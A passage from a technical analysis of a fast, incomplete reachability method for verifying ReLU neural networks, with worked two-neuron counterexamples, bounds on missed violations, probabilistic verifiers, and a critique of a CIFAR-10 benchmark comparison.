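where w contains the weights that connect the last hidden layer to y. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in its layer and a 0 for every inactive one. Switching to the neuron's output removes only the first matrix, Dₗ. If a neuron affects y only through later neurons that are inactive at the chosen input, its score is zero under either rule.

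The gradient also measures only the neuron's effect on later layers, not how much its weighted sum varies over the input set or whether that sum changes sign. For example, a first convolution layer that applies 32 three-by-three filters at every position of a 32-by-32 image has 32,768 neurons, but changing one pixel away from the edge affects only nine positions, or 288 neurons. The other neurons stay constant, so they can never split the set. A relaxation factor of 0.01 selects 328 neurons, and if the scores were unrelated to position, only about three of these would be among the 288.

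A program can avoid this waste by ranking only the neurons that cut the set. The exact algorithm already uses the signs at the vertices to find these neurons for each piece, so the restriction would take little extra computation. If a program ranks the whole layer, the relaxation factor may greatly overstate the share of possible splits that the analysis follows.

The ranking also depends on the choice of y. If y is the score for "plane" in the photograph of a plane, a neuron that affects only the score for "ship" has a gradient of zero, even if it causes a misclassification by raising the "ship" score above the "plane" score. Using the difference between the two scores as y would account for this neuron, but the photograph has eight other wrong classes, and the difference for each could give a different ranking.

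Finally, taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. If the property requires y to stay above some threshold, a neuron that can only raise y may rank above one that can lower it.

### Where the gradient is taken

The ranking depends on the input at which the program computes the gradient, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. The original image is a natural choice for pixel changes, since it lies at the centre of the box. A program could also compute a new gradient for each piece, for example at the average of its vertices. This would take more backward passes, but it would allow a neuron's rank to vary between pieces. The abstract of Yang's dissertation describes the method only as "considering selected sensitive neurons rather than all neurons in layers".

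The fast mode, which can miss violations, is a side feature of the released software. The *Veritex* README lists a separate CIFAR-10 script for it, but the list of main features mentions only exact and over-approximated output sets. The abstract of the 2022 workshop paper by Yang and colleagues also omits the fast mode, as does the summary of *Metacognition with Neural Network Verification and Repair Using Veritex* (2025), a book chapter on the tool.

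The script's example plot shows the computed reachable set as a blue area and the outputs of simulated inputs as black dots. This helps check an under-approximation, because a dot outside the blue area is an output that the fast analysis missed, provided that the simulated inputs come from the same input set.

### A violation that the ranking misses

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the ranking can fail. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and let

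h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5),

y = 1 + h₁ − 4h₂.

The property requires y to stay positive. The program takes the gradient at the reference input (0.2, 0) instead of the centre, (0, 0), because the first neuron's weighted sum is zero there, which leaves its gradient undefined.

The first neuron switches along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which divides the square into two equal triangles. The second neuron switches along a line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1), where both inputs are high. Exact analysis finds four regions:

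| Active neurons | Share of the square | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the first | 48.4% | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | 1 to 3 |
| neither | 48.4% | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1.6% | 7 − 3x₁ − 5x₂ | −1 to 1.5 |
| only the second | 1.6% | 7 − 4x₁ − 4x₂ | −1 to 1 |

The true minimum is −1, at the corner (1, 1), so the network violates the property.

Now suppose the relaxation factor is 0.5, which allows one sensitive neuron. At the reference input, the weighted sums are 0.2 and −1.3, so the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The gradients of y with respect to these sums are 1 and 0, and the method selects the first neuron.

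The first neuron cuts the square along the diagonal, and the method keeps both triangles. The second neuron then cuts a small triangle off each of them and leaves a quadrilateral. Since a quadrilateral has more vertices than a triangle, the method deletes both small triangles. The two remaining regions cover 96.9% of the square, but y is never below 1 on either, so the method reports a minimum of 1 and finds no violation.

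A much simpler test, running the network on the square's four corners, would have found the violation, because one of the corners is unsafe. This test takes almost no time. The method starts with that corner in its list of vertices but deletes it before computing the output there. Random testing would be less reliable, since unsafe inputs make up only 0.7% of the square and 100 random inputs would include one about half the time.

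Ranking by the gradient with respect to the neuron's output instead gives scores of 1 for the first neuron and 4 for the second, so the method selects the second and keeps both the corner triangle and the rest of the square. The first neuron cuts each of these pieces in two along the diagonal. Each half of the larger piece has four vertices, and each half of the corner triangle has three. Both halves of the corner triangle contain the point (1, 1), so the method finds the minimum of −1 whichever half it keeps.

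| | Gradient with respect to the neuron's input | Gradient with respect to the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the second neuron | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron split fully | first | second |
| Share of the square kept | 96.9% | 50% |
| Smallest y found | 1 | −1 |

The successful analysis keeps only about half as much of the square as the unsuccessful one. Depending on how the program breaks the tie in the large part, it may even delete the reference input, where y is 1.2. Keeping more of the input set therefore does not guarantee finding more violations, even on the same network.

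Moving the reference input would rarely improve the original ranking. The second neuron has a nonzero gradient only in the corner triangle, which covers 3.1% of the square. On 48.4% of the square, neither neuron is active, so both scores are zero and the choice is arbitrary. Averaging the absolute gradients over the whole square also selects the wrong neuron, because the average is 0.5 for the first neuron, which is active on half of the square, and 4 × 1/32 = 0.125 for the second.

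Scoring each neuron by its largest absolute gradient over the corners of the square works better here. The second neuron scores 4 at (1, 1), while the first never scores more than 1. An affine function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so every unstable first-layer neuron is active at one or more corners. Its own ReLU therefore can't reduce its score to zero, although inactive neurons in later layers still can. A box for one colour pixel has eight corners and would need eight backward passes. The number doubles with each additional input dimension, but the face lattice has the same limitation.

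Ranking by the neuron's output can also fail. Add a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and subtract 10h₃ from y. The new neuron's weighted sum is at most −1 on the square, so it never switches on and the network's outputs don't change. But its score is 10, the highest of the three. If the method can split only one neuron fully, it selects this one, which causes no split. The second neuron's cut then leaves a corner piece with fewer vertices than the rest, and the method deletes the violation again. The original ranking gives the third neuron a score of zero, but it gives the second neuron zero too. Removing the neurons that never split, then ranking the others by their outputs, would solve the problem in this example.

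## What can be proved about missed violations

Any violation that the fast method finds is real, but no published result bounds what it can miss. A user can bound the missed violations for a particular network by keeping track of the deleted pieces, and several newer methods have this tracking built in.

### What holds for every network

Each stored piece P is exactly the image A(Q) of its linear region Q, where A is the affine map that the layers processed so far apply to Q. This is true at the start, when P and Q both equal the input set X. It remains true after every later step because the method cuts Q whenever it cuts P, and each layer then acts on every piece as an affine map. Deleting a piece does not change the others.

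After the last layer, the remaining pieces P₁, …, Pᵣ have regions Q₁, …, Qᵣ inside X, and Pᵢ = N(Qᵢ). Therefore

P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pᵣ = N(Q₁ ∪ … ∪ Qᵣ) ⊆ N(X) = R(X).

If a forbidden output lies in Pᵢ, some input in Qᵢ produces it, and backtracking finds that input.

The proof holds whichever pieces the method deletes, so a program that deleted pieces at random would have the same guarantee. The proof also covers Yang and colleagues' rule for max pooling layers, which differs from their ReLU rule. When a hyperplane marks where a selected value equals an unselected one, the method discards the piece on which the unselected value is larger, regardless of the piece's size. It counts vertices only when neither value is selected.

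Let k be the number of selected neurons, over all layers, that split at least one piece. There are at most 2ᵏ final pieces. As within a single layer, the method keeps both halves of a split only at selected neurons, so any two final pieces differ in whether some selected neuron is active. In pooling layers, each comparison of two selected values that splits a piece adds one to k.

The limit of 2^k pieces is 1,024 for k = 10 and about a billion for k = 30. This limit bounds the running time, but a small number of pieces may contain most of the reachable set or very little of it.

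### Why the relaxation factor gives no guarantee

Yang and colleagues give no bound on what their method misses. They describe the relaxation factor as a trade-off between computation time and completeness, and they base their claim that a small factor still gives a good approximation of the reachable set on experiments. The factor alone cannot give a bound, as a few changes to the earlier two-neuron network show.

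That network computes y = 1 + h₁ − 4h₂ on the square [−1, 1]², where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). The output y must stay positive. The method reported a minimum of 1 with a factor of 0.5, but the true minimum is −1, at the corner (1, 1).

If the 4 is replaced with any positive number a, the second neuron is still inactive at the reference input, so its gradient is still zero. The method therefore selects the same neuron, keeps the same two regions and reports the same minimum of 1. The true minimum is 1 − a/2, which is −1,999 when a = 4,000.

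The missed violations can also cover much of the input set. If the threshold in the second neuron is 0.25 instead of 1.5, the deleted corner makes up 38% of the square. With a = 1,000, nearly every input in that corner violates the property, but the method still returns a minimum of 1.

A factor close to 1 does not rule out missed violations either. If we replace the first neuron with 99 copies of itself, each with 1/99 of its weight in the output, the layer has 100 neurons and computes the same function. A factor of 0.99 selects all 99 copies, which have small but nonzero gradients, and leaves out the neuron that causes the violation. With enough copies, the same happens for any factor below 1.

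These networks are contrived, and a few random tests would expose the one that fails on 38% of its inputs. Trained networks may well behave better, but any assurance has to come from something the user measures on the specific network, such as the volume of the deleted regions, the network's rate of change or its outputs on sampled inputs. The bounds below use these quantities. They follow from the definitions and are not results from the 2021 paper.

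### Coverage

Let c be the coverage, the share of the volume of X that lies in the kept regions Q₁, …, Qᵣ. These regions can overlap only along their boundaries, so c is the sum of their volumes divided by the volume of X. Backtracking already supplies their vertices, and for one colour pixel the regions are three-dimensional, so their volumes take little time to compute.

The method analyses the kept regions exactly, so any undetected violation must lie in the rest of X. Undetected violations therefore make up at most 1 − c of the input volume. If the method finds violations in a share v of the volume, the total violating share is between v and v + 1 − c.

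In the two-neuron example, c is 96.875% and v is zero, so the violating share is at most 3.125%. Its true value is about 0.70%. Ranking the neurons by the gradient with respect to their outputs covered only 50% but found the violation. In that run, v is 0.31% or 0.39%, depending on how the program breaks ties, and the upper limit on the violating share is just over 50%. The run therefore proves the network unsafe but only loosely bounds the size of the unsafe region.

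Coverage can fall quickly as unselected neurons cut the set. If each cut deletes a tenth of what remains, 20 cuts leave 12% of the volume and 50 cuts leave 0.5%. When coverage is that low, the bound is true but nearly useless. Yang and colleagues report running times and numbers of pieces but not coverage, so their results do not show how much of the volume remained for their networks.

When exact volumes take too long to compute, a program can estimate c by running the network on random inputs and checking how often the activation pattern matches that of a kept piece.

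### Rate of change

Under some conditions, an under-approximation can even prove safety. Suppose that

- y is at least m on all the kept regions,
- y changes at a rate of at most L, so that |y(x) − y(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs, and
- every deleted input lies within a distance h of some kept input.

For a deleted input x with a kept input x′ nearby,

y(x) ≥ y(x′) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ m − Lh.

If m is greater than Lh, y is positive on the whole input set and the network is safe.

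The program can compute m as the smallest value of y at the vertices of the kept output pieces. A valid L is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors (the spectral norms of their weight matrices), because ReLU and non-overlapping max pooling never increase distances. For h, the program only needs to measure how far the vertices of each deleted piece are from one kept region, because the distance to a convex region is a convex function and is therefore largest on a polytope at a vertex.

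In the example, m is 1. The steepest slope is √34, or about 5.83, and the corner (1, 1) is 0.354 from the nearest kept input, so Lh is about 2.06. The test fails, as it should for an unsafe network. Other values of a show how strict it is:

| Weight a | True minimum of y | Lh | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | proves safety |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 1.07 | inconclusive |
| 4 | −1 | 2.06 | inconclusive |

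The network is safe for every a below 2, and the test proves this for every a below about 1.73. The gap is small because the network has one hidden layer and the product of the stretching factors happens to equal the true maximum slope. In deeper networks, the product can be far larger than the true maximum slope. If ten layers each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3, for example, the product is 59,049, and the test succeeds only if the deleted inputs are extremely close to kept ones.

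### Sampling the deleted part

A user can also test random inputs from the deleted part. If a share p of that part violates the property, N independent uniform samples all miss the violations with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

If a fraction p of the deleted part violates the property, the probability that N independent, uniform samples all miss the violations is (1 − p)^N. This is less than b once p exceeds ln(1/b)/N. So if none of the N samples violates the property, then with confidence 1 − b, at most a fraction ln(1/b)/N of the deleted part does. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the limit is 0.069% of the deleted part, or 0.0022% of the square in the example.

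Violations occupy 22.5% of the deleted corner, so this test would fail almost at once. The chance that 100 samples from the corner all miss them is about one in 10¹¹, whereas 100 samples from the whole square all miss them about half the time.

The program gets this advantage only if it stores the deleted pieces and samples inside them. If it instead drew inputs from the whole square and discarded those in kept regions, only one in 32 would be useful. Testing the whole square with the same number of network runs would give the same limit on the overall violating share, so the reachability analysis would have contributed nothing.

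Sampling alone can answer broader questions, but with more samples. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks whether a network's output stays in a given set with a chosen probability. For a probability of 99.9% at 99.9% confidence, the formula above needs 6,908 samples without a violation. One of the toolbox's two methods needs 12,510 samples and also computes how far to enlarge or shrink the set to meet the chosen probability. The other estimates an entire distribution function to within 0.001 and needs 3,800,452 samples. UR4NNV, the under-approximation tool of Liang and colleagues, also gives a confidence level when its search ends without finding a violation.

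A limit on the number of violating inputs does not limit how badly they violate the property. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) discuss this weakness in a related guarantee in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. Their method estimates the range of each neuron's values from samples. A classical result by Wilks limits the fraction of inputs that produce values outside the estimated range, but not how far outside those values are. To bound the size of this error, they also use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima.

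For the fast method, the rate of change L can serve the same purpose. If y is zero or negative at some input, then y is at most δ at every input within δ/L of that input. At least a quarter of the disc with that radius lies inside the square, so y is at most δ over an area of at least π(δ/L)²/4. If the samples rule out an area that large, we can conclude at the chosen confidence that y is positive everywhere.

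The rate-of-change test was inconclusive for the safe network with a = 1.9, but the combined test passes. With 10,000 samples from the deleted corner and 99.9% confidence, the calculation works for δ = 0.032, and no sample's output is that low because the network's output never falls below 0.05. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension. Halving δ takes four times as many samples in this square, eight times as many for one colour pixel and 4,096 times as many for four colour pixels.

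### When a small violating share still matters

Coverage and plain sampling measure volume. Volume is a probability only if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the input set, and an attacker does not choose inputs that way. In the two-neuron example, an attacker who tries the four corners would still find the unsafe area if it were a hundred times smaller, as long as it included the corner (1, 1).

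Ordinary inputs are also unevenly spread. A camera records an overexposed pixel at the maximum value of all three colours, which is a corner of the input box if the box extends that far. Even a failure that affects one image in a million occurs about once a day in a system that processes a million images a day.

Volume becomes more misleading as the dimension grows. A region that extends from one corner halfway along every side of the box fills an eighth of the volume for one colour pixel, 1/4,096 for four pixels and about a billionth for ten. Random sampling would almost never hit the ten-pixel region, but an attacker who follows the network's gradient may find it easily.

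Marzari and colleagues argue that formal solvers are too conservative when adversarial examples are rare or the user knows the input distribution. A solver rejects a whole region because of a single adversarial input, even a one-pixel change, whether the violation is isolated or part of a large unsafe region. The objection is reasonable for sensor noise, since noise isn't chosen to cause a violation. For a network exposed to attackers, a small share of violating inputs is not enough assurance, and the user needs exact analysis, a successful over-approximation, or a test that limits the output at every input, such as the rate-of-change test.

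### Methods that return a range of probabilities

For random inputs, some verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network is safe. They can also leave parts of the input set unresolved, but they account for these parts in the gap between the bounds.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so the probability of each box is easy to compute. CROWN, a verifier that over-approximates the output with linear bounds, checks whether a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The limits on the probability of safety are

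Lₛ = total probability of the safe boxes,

Uₛ = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes.

The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the undecided boxes. The algorithm repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box, samples points in it and uses them to fit a regression tree, which divides the box roughly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between the limits and that the undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen threshold. The limits are valid whenever the program stops, because both are calculated only from boxes that CROWN has settled.

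Three boxes are enough to bound the probability of safety in the two-neuron example, using a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one. The second neuron is inactive where x₁ is at most 0.5, which is 75% of the square, and where x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5, which is another 18.75%. Both boxes are safe. The small box with both inputs between 0.9 and 1 is entirely unsafe and makes up 0.25%. The probability of safety is therefore between 93.75% and 99.75%, and the true value is 99.30%. These boxes leave 6% of the square undecided, compared with 3.125% for the fast method, but they include the violation.

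ProbStars apply the same idea to reachable sets. A ProbStar is a star set whose coefficients α follow a Gaussian distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines it by a centre c, a matrix V, inequalities Cα ≤ d and the distribution of α. Its points are c + Vα for each α that satisfies the inequalities, and its probability is the probability that α satisfies them. Cutting a ProbStar gives two ProbStars, each with its own probability.

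*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) describes a tool that uses ProbStars in an exact and an approximate mode. The approximate mode discards every intermediate set with probability below a chosen threshold. It deletes branches, as Yang and colleagues' method does, but no single deletion can lose more probability than the threshold, whereas the vertex rule can delete most of a piece.

On ACAS Xu network 1-6, the exact mode produced 376,352 output sets in 1,287 seconds and computed a violation probability of 0.0000091. With a threshold of 0.00001, the approximate mode produced 4,874 sets in 228 seconds and gave a range from 0.0000039 to 0.054. The range contains the exact value, but its upper limit is almost 6,000 times that value. Many deletions that each remove little probability can together remove far more than the probability of a violation.

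Other figures from Tran and colleagues suggest that the ranges are less reliable in practice than in theory. On network 1-7, every input in the set violates the property being tested, so the violation probability equals the probability of the whole set, 0.98657. The approximate mode's range, 0.98497 to 0.98531, does not include this value. On network 1-6, ten million random samples contained four violations, but about 90 would be expected from the exact mode's result. Errors in the numerical estimates of the sets' probabilities could explain both discrepancies.

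Li and colleagues compared their boxes with ProbStars on ACAS Xu networks and on controllers for landing a rocket, which have nine inputs. The table gives some of their results with parallel computation:

| Network and property | Width of range, boxes | Width of range, ProbStars | Time, boxes | Time, ProbStars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6, property 2 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 47 s | 316 s |
| ACAS Xu 2-9, property 2 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 249 s | 747 s |
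| ACAS Xu 3-7, property 2 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 386 s | 465 s |
| Rocket lander 0, property 1 | 0.652 | 0.715 | 34 s | 141 s |
| Rocket lander 1, property 2 | 0.079 | 0.357 | 13 s | 117 s |

The box method gave the narrower range in every case. The times are harder to compare, because the box method ran on a graphics processor and the ProbStar tool on ordinary processor cores. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on ACAS Xu network 1-6, which probably improved their result in the first row. On rocket lander 0, we learn little about property 1 from either method, since a range of width 0.65 leaves most of the probability undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

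Splitting at neurons instead of dividing the input space into boxes reduces this problem. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits one neuron at a time, as Yang and colleagues do, but keeps both halves and puts linear bounds on the neurons not yet split. Each branch then has a lower and an upper limit on its contribution to the probability of safety, and the algorithm next splits the branch with the widest gap between them. It can rank neurons by the probability that the linear bounds leave the sign of the neuron's weighted sum undecided, instead of by a gradient. A poor ranking makes the limits tighten more slowly but cannot remove a violation from the analysis. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and in their experiments it outperformed earlier probabilistic verifiers on problems with medium- to high-dimensional inputs.

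## Measured speed and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues measured how much time their fast method saves on a trained network, but not how many violations it misses. Their comparison with other verifiers tests the exact method, so it provides no direct evidence about the fast one. The comparison also identifies many unsafe images that someone could use to test the fast method.

### Time and number of sets

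The controlled test of the relaxation factor uses one CIFAR-10 image and varies the three colour values of one pixel. Yang and colleagues ran it with three perturbations ε and six factors, and obtained these running times and numbers of output sets:

| Relaxation factor | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.3 s, 124 sets | 5.2 s, 126 sets | 5.2 s, 143 sets |
| 0.2 | 8.6 s, 1,602 sets | 16.3 s, 6,409 sets | 24.2 s, 11,445 sets |
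| 0.4 | 12.5 s, 4,109 sets | 37.0 s, 22,902 sets | 66.4 s, 44,986 sets |
| 0.6 | 23.7 s, 14,274 sets | 115.5 s, 95,929 sets | 268.3 s, 223,970 sets |
| 0.8 | 32.3 s, 22,449 sets | 289.5 s, 261,140 sets | 968.7 s, 835,045 sets |
| 1.0 (exact) | 48.7 s, 42,931 sets | 765.5 s, 766,849 sets | 2,930.1 s, 2,722,864 sets |

At ε = 0.10, exact analysis took 49 minutes, while the approximate method with a factor of 0.01 took 5.2 seconds, making it about 560 times as fast. It kept about 0.005% of the sets. At ε = 0.02, it was only nine times as fast, because exact analysis took 49 seconds and the approximate method still took five.

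Those five seconds look like fixed overhead, since they hardly change with ε. Yang and colleagues say their algorithm computes 1,000 output sets per second. The exact runs produced 880 to 1,000 sets per second, but the runs with a factor of 0.01 produced fewer than 30.

Yang and colleagues also write that the running time and the number of sets grow exponentially with the factor. Exponential growth would multiply the number of sets by the same amount at every equal step. The actual multipliers are:

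| Step in the factor | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

At ε = 0.10, "exponential" roughly describes the growth in the number of sets for factors between 0.2 and 1.0, where the average multiplier is 3.9, but not for factors below 0.2. At the average rate above 0.2, lowering the factor from 0.2 to 0.01 would have divided the number of sets by about 3.7, but it divided the number by 80. Most of the possible compromises between speed and completeness may therefore lie between 0.01 and 0.2, a range the test did not cover.

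The same factor also keeps a smaller share of the sets when the box is larger. From ε = 0.02 to ε = 0.10, the volume of the box grows 125-fold and the number of sets in the exact computation grows 63-fold. With a factor of 0.01, the number of sets grows by only 15%, so the share kept falls from 0.29% to 0.005%. A factor of 0.01 may therefore work well for small perturbations but not as well for larger ones.

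The speed-up on a typical image is probably smaller than 560-fold. Exact analysis took 766 seconds on this image at ε = 0.06, but averaged 75 seconds in the 100-image comparison at ε = 0.05. If the fast method still takes about five seconds, it would be about 15 times as fast on an average image. This is a rough estimate because Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two tests used the same network and hardware.

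### What the plots show about accuracy

The evidence for accuracy is a set of plots, each showing two of the network's ten output scores, with the correct class on the horizontal axis and its closest competitor on the vertical axis. For one pixel with ε = 1, Yang and colleagues draw the exact reachable set in grey and the fast method's result in red. They judge that a factor of 0.01 already approximates the outline of the exact set well. A second group of plots covers the three smaller perturbations with factors of 0.01, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

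The outline is useful because it shows how close the outputs come to the diagonal. Outputs past the diagonal are violations, because the competitor's score exceeds that of the correct class. If the red area reaches as far towards the diagonal as the grey area does, the fast method has found nearly the worst case for those two classes.

But a similar outline does not mean that the method has analysed most of the inputs. A network's output changes continuously, so neighbouring regions have similar outputs, and a few regions scattered across the box can trace much of the outline. The plot also omits the other eight scores, so inputs that lie far apart can appear at the same point, and the plot cannot show a violation in which a third class wins.

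For the plot with ε = 1, Yang and colleagues divided the box into several parts so that processors could work on them in parallel, which may also have helped produce the good outline. The fast method always keeps at least one piece of each part, so the kept regions are spread across the box whatever the factor. If the researchers divided the smaller boxes in the same way, this could also explain why the number of sets at a factor of 0.01 stays between 124 and 143. They do not report the number of parts, so it is unclear how much of the good outline comes from the choice of neurons.

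The description also omits the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a box with ε = 1 extends beyond that range, and some of the plotted outputs come from inputs that aren't valid images.

Yang and colleagues do not report coverage, but their set counts show how large the kept regions would have to be to cover any given share of the box. The fast method kept 143 of 2,722,864 regions at ε = 0.10, so

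coverage = (143 / 2,722,864) × (average volume of a kept region / average volume of all regions).

The kept regions would have to be about 190 times as large as the average region to cover 1% of the box, and about 9,500 times as large to cover half of it. Linear regions vary in size, and the method may well favour large ones, but high coverage seems unlikely when it requires regions so much larger than average.

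A search with low coverage can still be good at finding violations, as the two-neuron example showed. The plots suggest that a few regions can cover much of this network's range of outputs, but they can't show how often the method misses the last small corner that crosses the diagonal.

### The comparison on 100 images

In the largest experiment, Yang and colleagues ran exact face-lattice analysis on 100 CIFAR-10 images, changing one sensitive pixel in each, with a limit of one hour per image. They compared it with two modes of NNV and four other methods:

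- NNV's exact mode splits star sets at every unstable neuron, and its approximate mode encloses the result in a single larger set.
- DeepZono encloses the possible values in zonotopes, a symmetric kind of polytope that takes little computation to carry through a layer.
- DeepPoly gives each neuron one lower and one upper linear bound.
- RefineZono and RefinePoly spend more computation to tighten the results of DeepZono and DeepPoly.

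Each cell in the next table gives the number of images in the order safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face lattice, exact | 78 / 22 / 0 / 0 | 35 / 65 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 83 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 87 / 0 / 8 |
| NNV, exact | 77 / 22 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 5 / 88 / 3 | out of memory | out of memory |
| NNV, approximate | 66 / 0 / 34 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 98 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 67 / 33 | 0 / 0 / <67 / >33 |
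| DeepZono | 76 / 0 / 24 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 |
| RefineZono | 76 / 0 / 24 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 |
| DeepPoly | 75 / 0 / 25 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 95 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 |
| RefinePoly | 77 / 0 / 23 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 90 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 |

The total times for all 100 images, in seconds, were:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
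|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face lattice, exact | 5,241 | 7,549 | 16,135 | 22,835 |
| NNV, exact | 27,335 | 131,138 | – | – |
| NNV, approximate | 2,303 | 29,738 | 193,907 | – |
| DeepZono | 1,552 | 2,077 | 3,079 | 3,935 |
| RefineZono | 1,754 | 2,383 | 3,382 | 4,224 |
| DeepPoly | 76,019 | 76,720 | 76,369 | 75,887 |
| RefinePoly | 146,763 | 186,558 | 198,058 | 219,365 |

The clearest result is the face lattice's advantage over NNV's exact mode, which solves the same verification problem. At ε = 0.01, the face lattice was about five times as fast, and the two tools' results agreed closely, which is a useful check on both. At ε = 0.05, NNV ran out of its 128 gigabytes of memory on most images, while the face lattice settled all 100. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind both NNV modes, had already described this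 memory problem with larger input sets.

Yang and colleagues attribute the over-approximation methods' many unknown answers to the looseness of the computed sets. That is only part of the reason, because an over-approximation cannot prove an image unsafe, however tight it is. At ε = 0.15, at least 87 of the 100 images are unsafe, so "unknown" is the best answer such a method could give for them. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the looseness, and a fairer measure is the share of safe images that a method proves safe. At ε = 0.01, RefinePoly proved 77 of the 78 safe images. At ε = 0.05, it proved 10 of 35 and DeepPoly proved 5, while DeepZono, RefineZono and NNV's approximate mode proved none.

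Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues write in the text that their method verifies all images within the time limit, but their table lists 4 timeouts at ε = 0.10 and 8 at ε = 0.15. Eight one-hour timeouts would take 28,800 seconds, more than the total of 22,835 seconds. The counts for NNV's exact mode at ε = 0.05 add up to 99. DeepPoly's time at ε = 0.01 is printed as "7,6019", presumably a misprint for 76,019, since its other three totals are close to that number. These inconsistencies don't reverse the main result, but they make average times at the two larger perturbations unreliable.

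Yang and colleagues also do not say whether they removed images that the network already misclassified before any pixels were changed. An image counts as unsafe if its box contains any misclassified input, and the box includes the original image, so any such images would count as unsafe at every ε. They could account for many of the 22 unsafe images at ε = 0.01, which leaves it unclear how many became unsafe because of the pixel change. When Tran and colleagues tested another CIFAR-10 network on 100 images, it classified only 48 correctly. On that network, NNV's approximate mode proved slightly more images safe than the zonotope method DeepZ, which Yang and colleagues call DeepZono. DeepZ did better in the 2021 comparison, so the ranking of these methods evidently depends on the network and the input sets.

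### How the 2021 tools compare with the field

The one-pixel task suits the face lattice, which cannot handle perturbations of the whole image. The other methods can handle more free inputs. In the field's 2021 competition, the CIFAR-10 tests let every pixel vary, usually by a few steps on the 255-step colour scale, and gave tools between 5 and 12 minutes per image. Tran and colleagues argue that the size of the input set affects verification more than any other factor, including network size. If so, the results on 100 images are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on whole-image perturbations.

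The comparison also omits several strong tools of the time. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, report these scores, out of a possible 800:

| Tool | Score | In the comparison by Yang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.7 | no |
| VeriNet | 705.0 | no |
| ERAN | 643.4 | yes, through four of its methods |
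| OVAL | 581.8 | no |
| NNV | 57.2 | yes |

The ERAN toolkit contains DeepZono, DeepPoly and their refined versions. OVAL would have been an especially relevant competitor because it can divide the input box instead of splitting at neurons when a network has few inputs, and a one-pixel box has only three inputs.

The full ERAN tool would probably also have done better than its four methods did separately. According to Bak and colleagues, its incomplete mode first searches for a violation with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. It computes bounds only if the attack fails. This search could have changed many of the "unknown" answers to "unsafe" within seconds.

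The comparison is also now five years old. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, NNV came fifth and ERAN did not take part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The 2021 figures support the narrower conclusion that, for changes to one pixel, exact analysis with face lattices was faster than exact analysis with NNV's star sets and settled many images that the over-approximations of the time could not.

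### How to measure missed violations

The 100-image comparison supplies what a test of the shortcut needs, which is a list of cases with known answers. Across the four perturbations, exact analysis found 257 unsafe cases. Someone could run the fast method on each of them, after removing images that the network misclassifies without any change, and calculate

miss rate = 1 − (cases in which the fast method finds a violation) / (unsafe cases).

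With a factor of 0.01, running all 257 cases would take about 22 minutes at 5.2 seconds each. Repeating the test with other factors would show how much each increase improves the search. If the fast method were run on only the 65 unsafe images at ε = 0.05 and found a violation in all of them, its miss rate on similar images would be below about 4.5% with 95% confidence.

Measuring coverage as well would take little extra work, and the fast-analysis script in *Veritex* would be a natural place to add the calculation.

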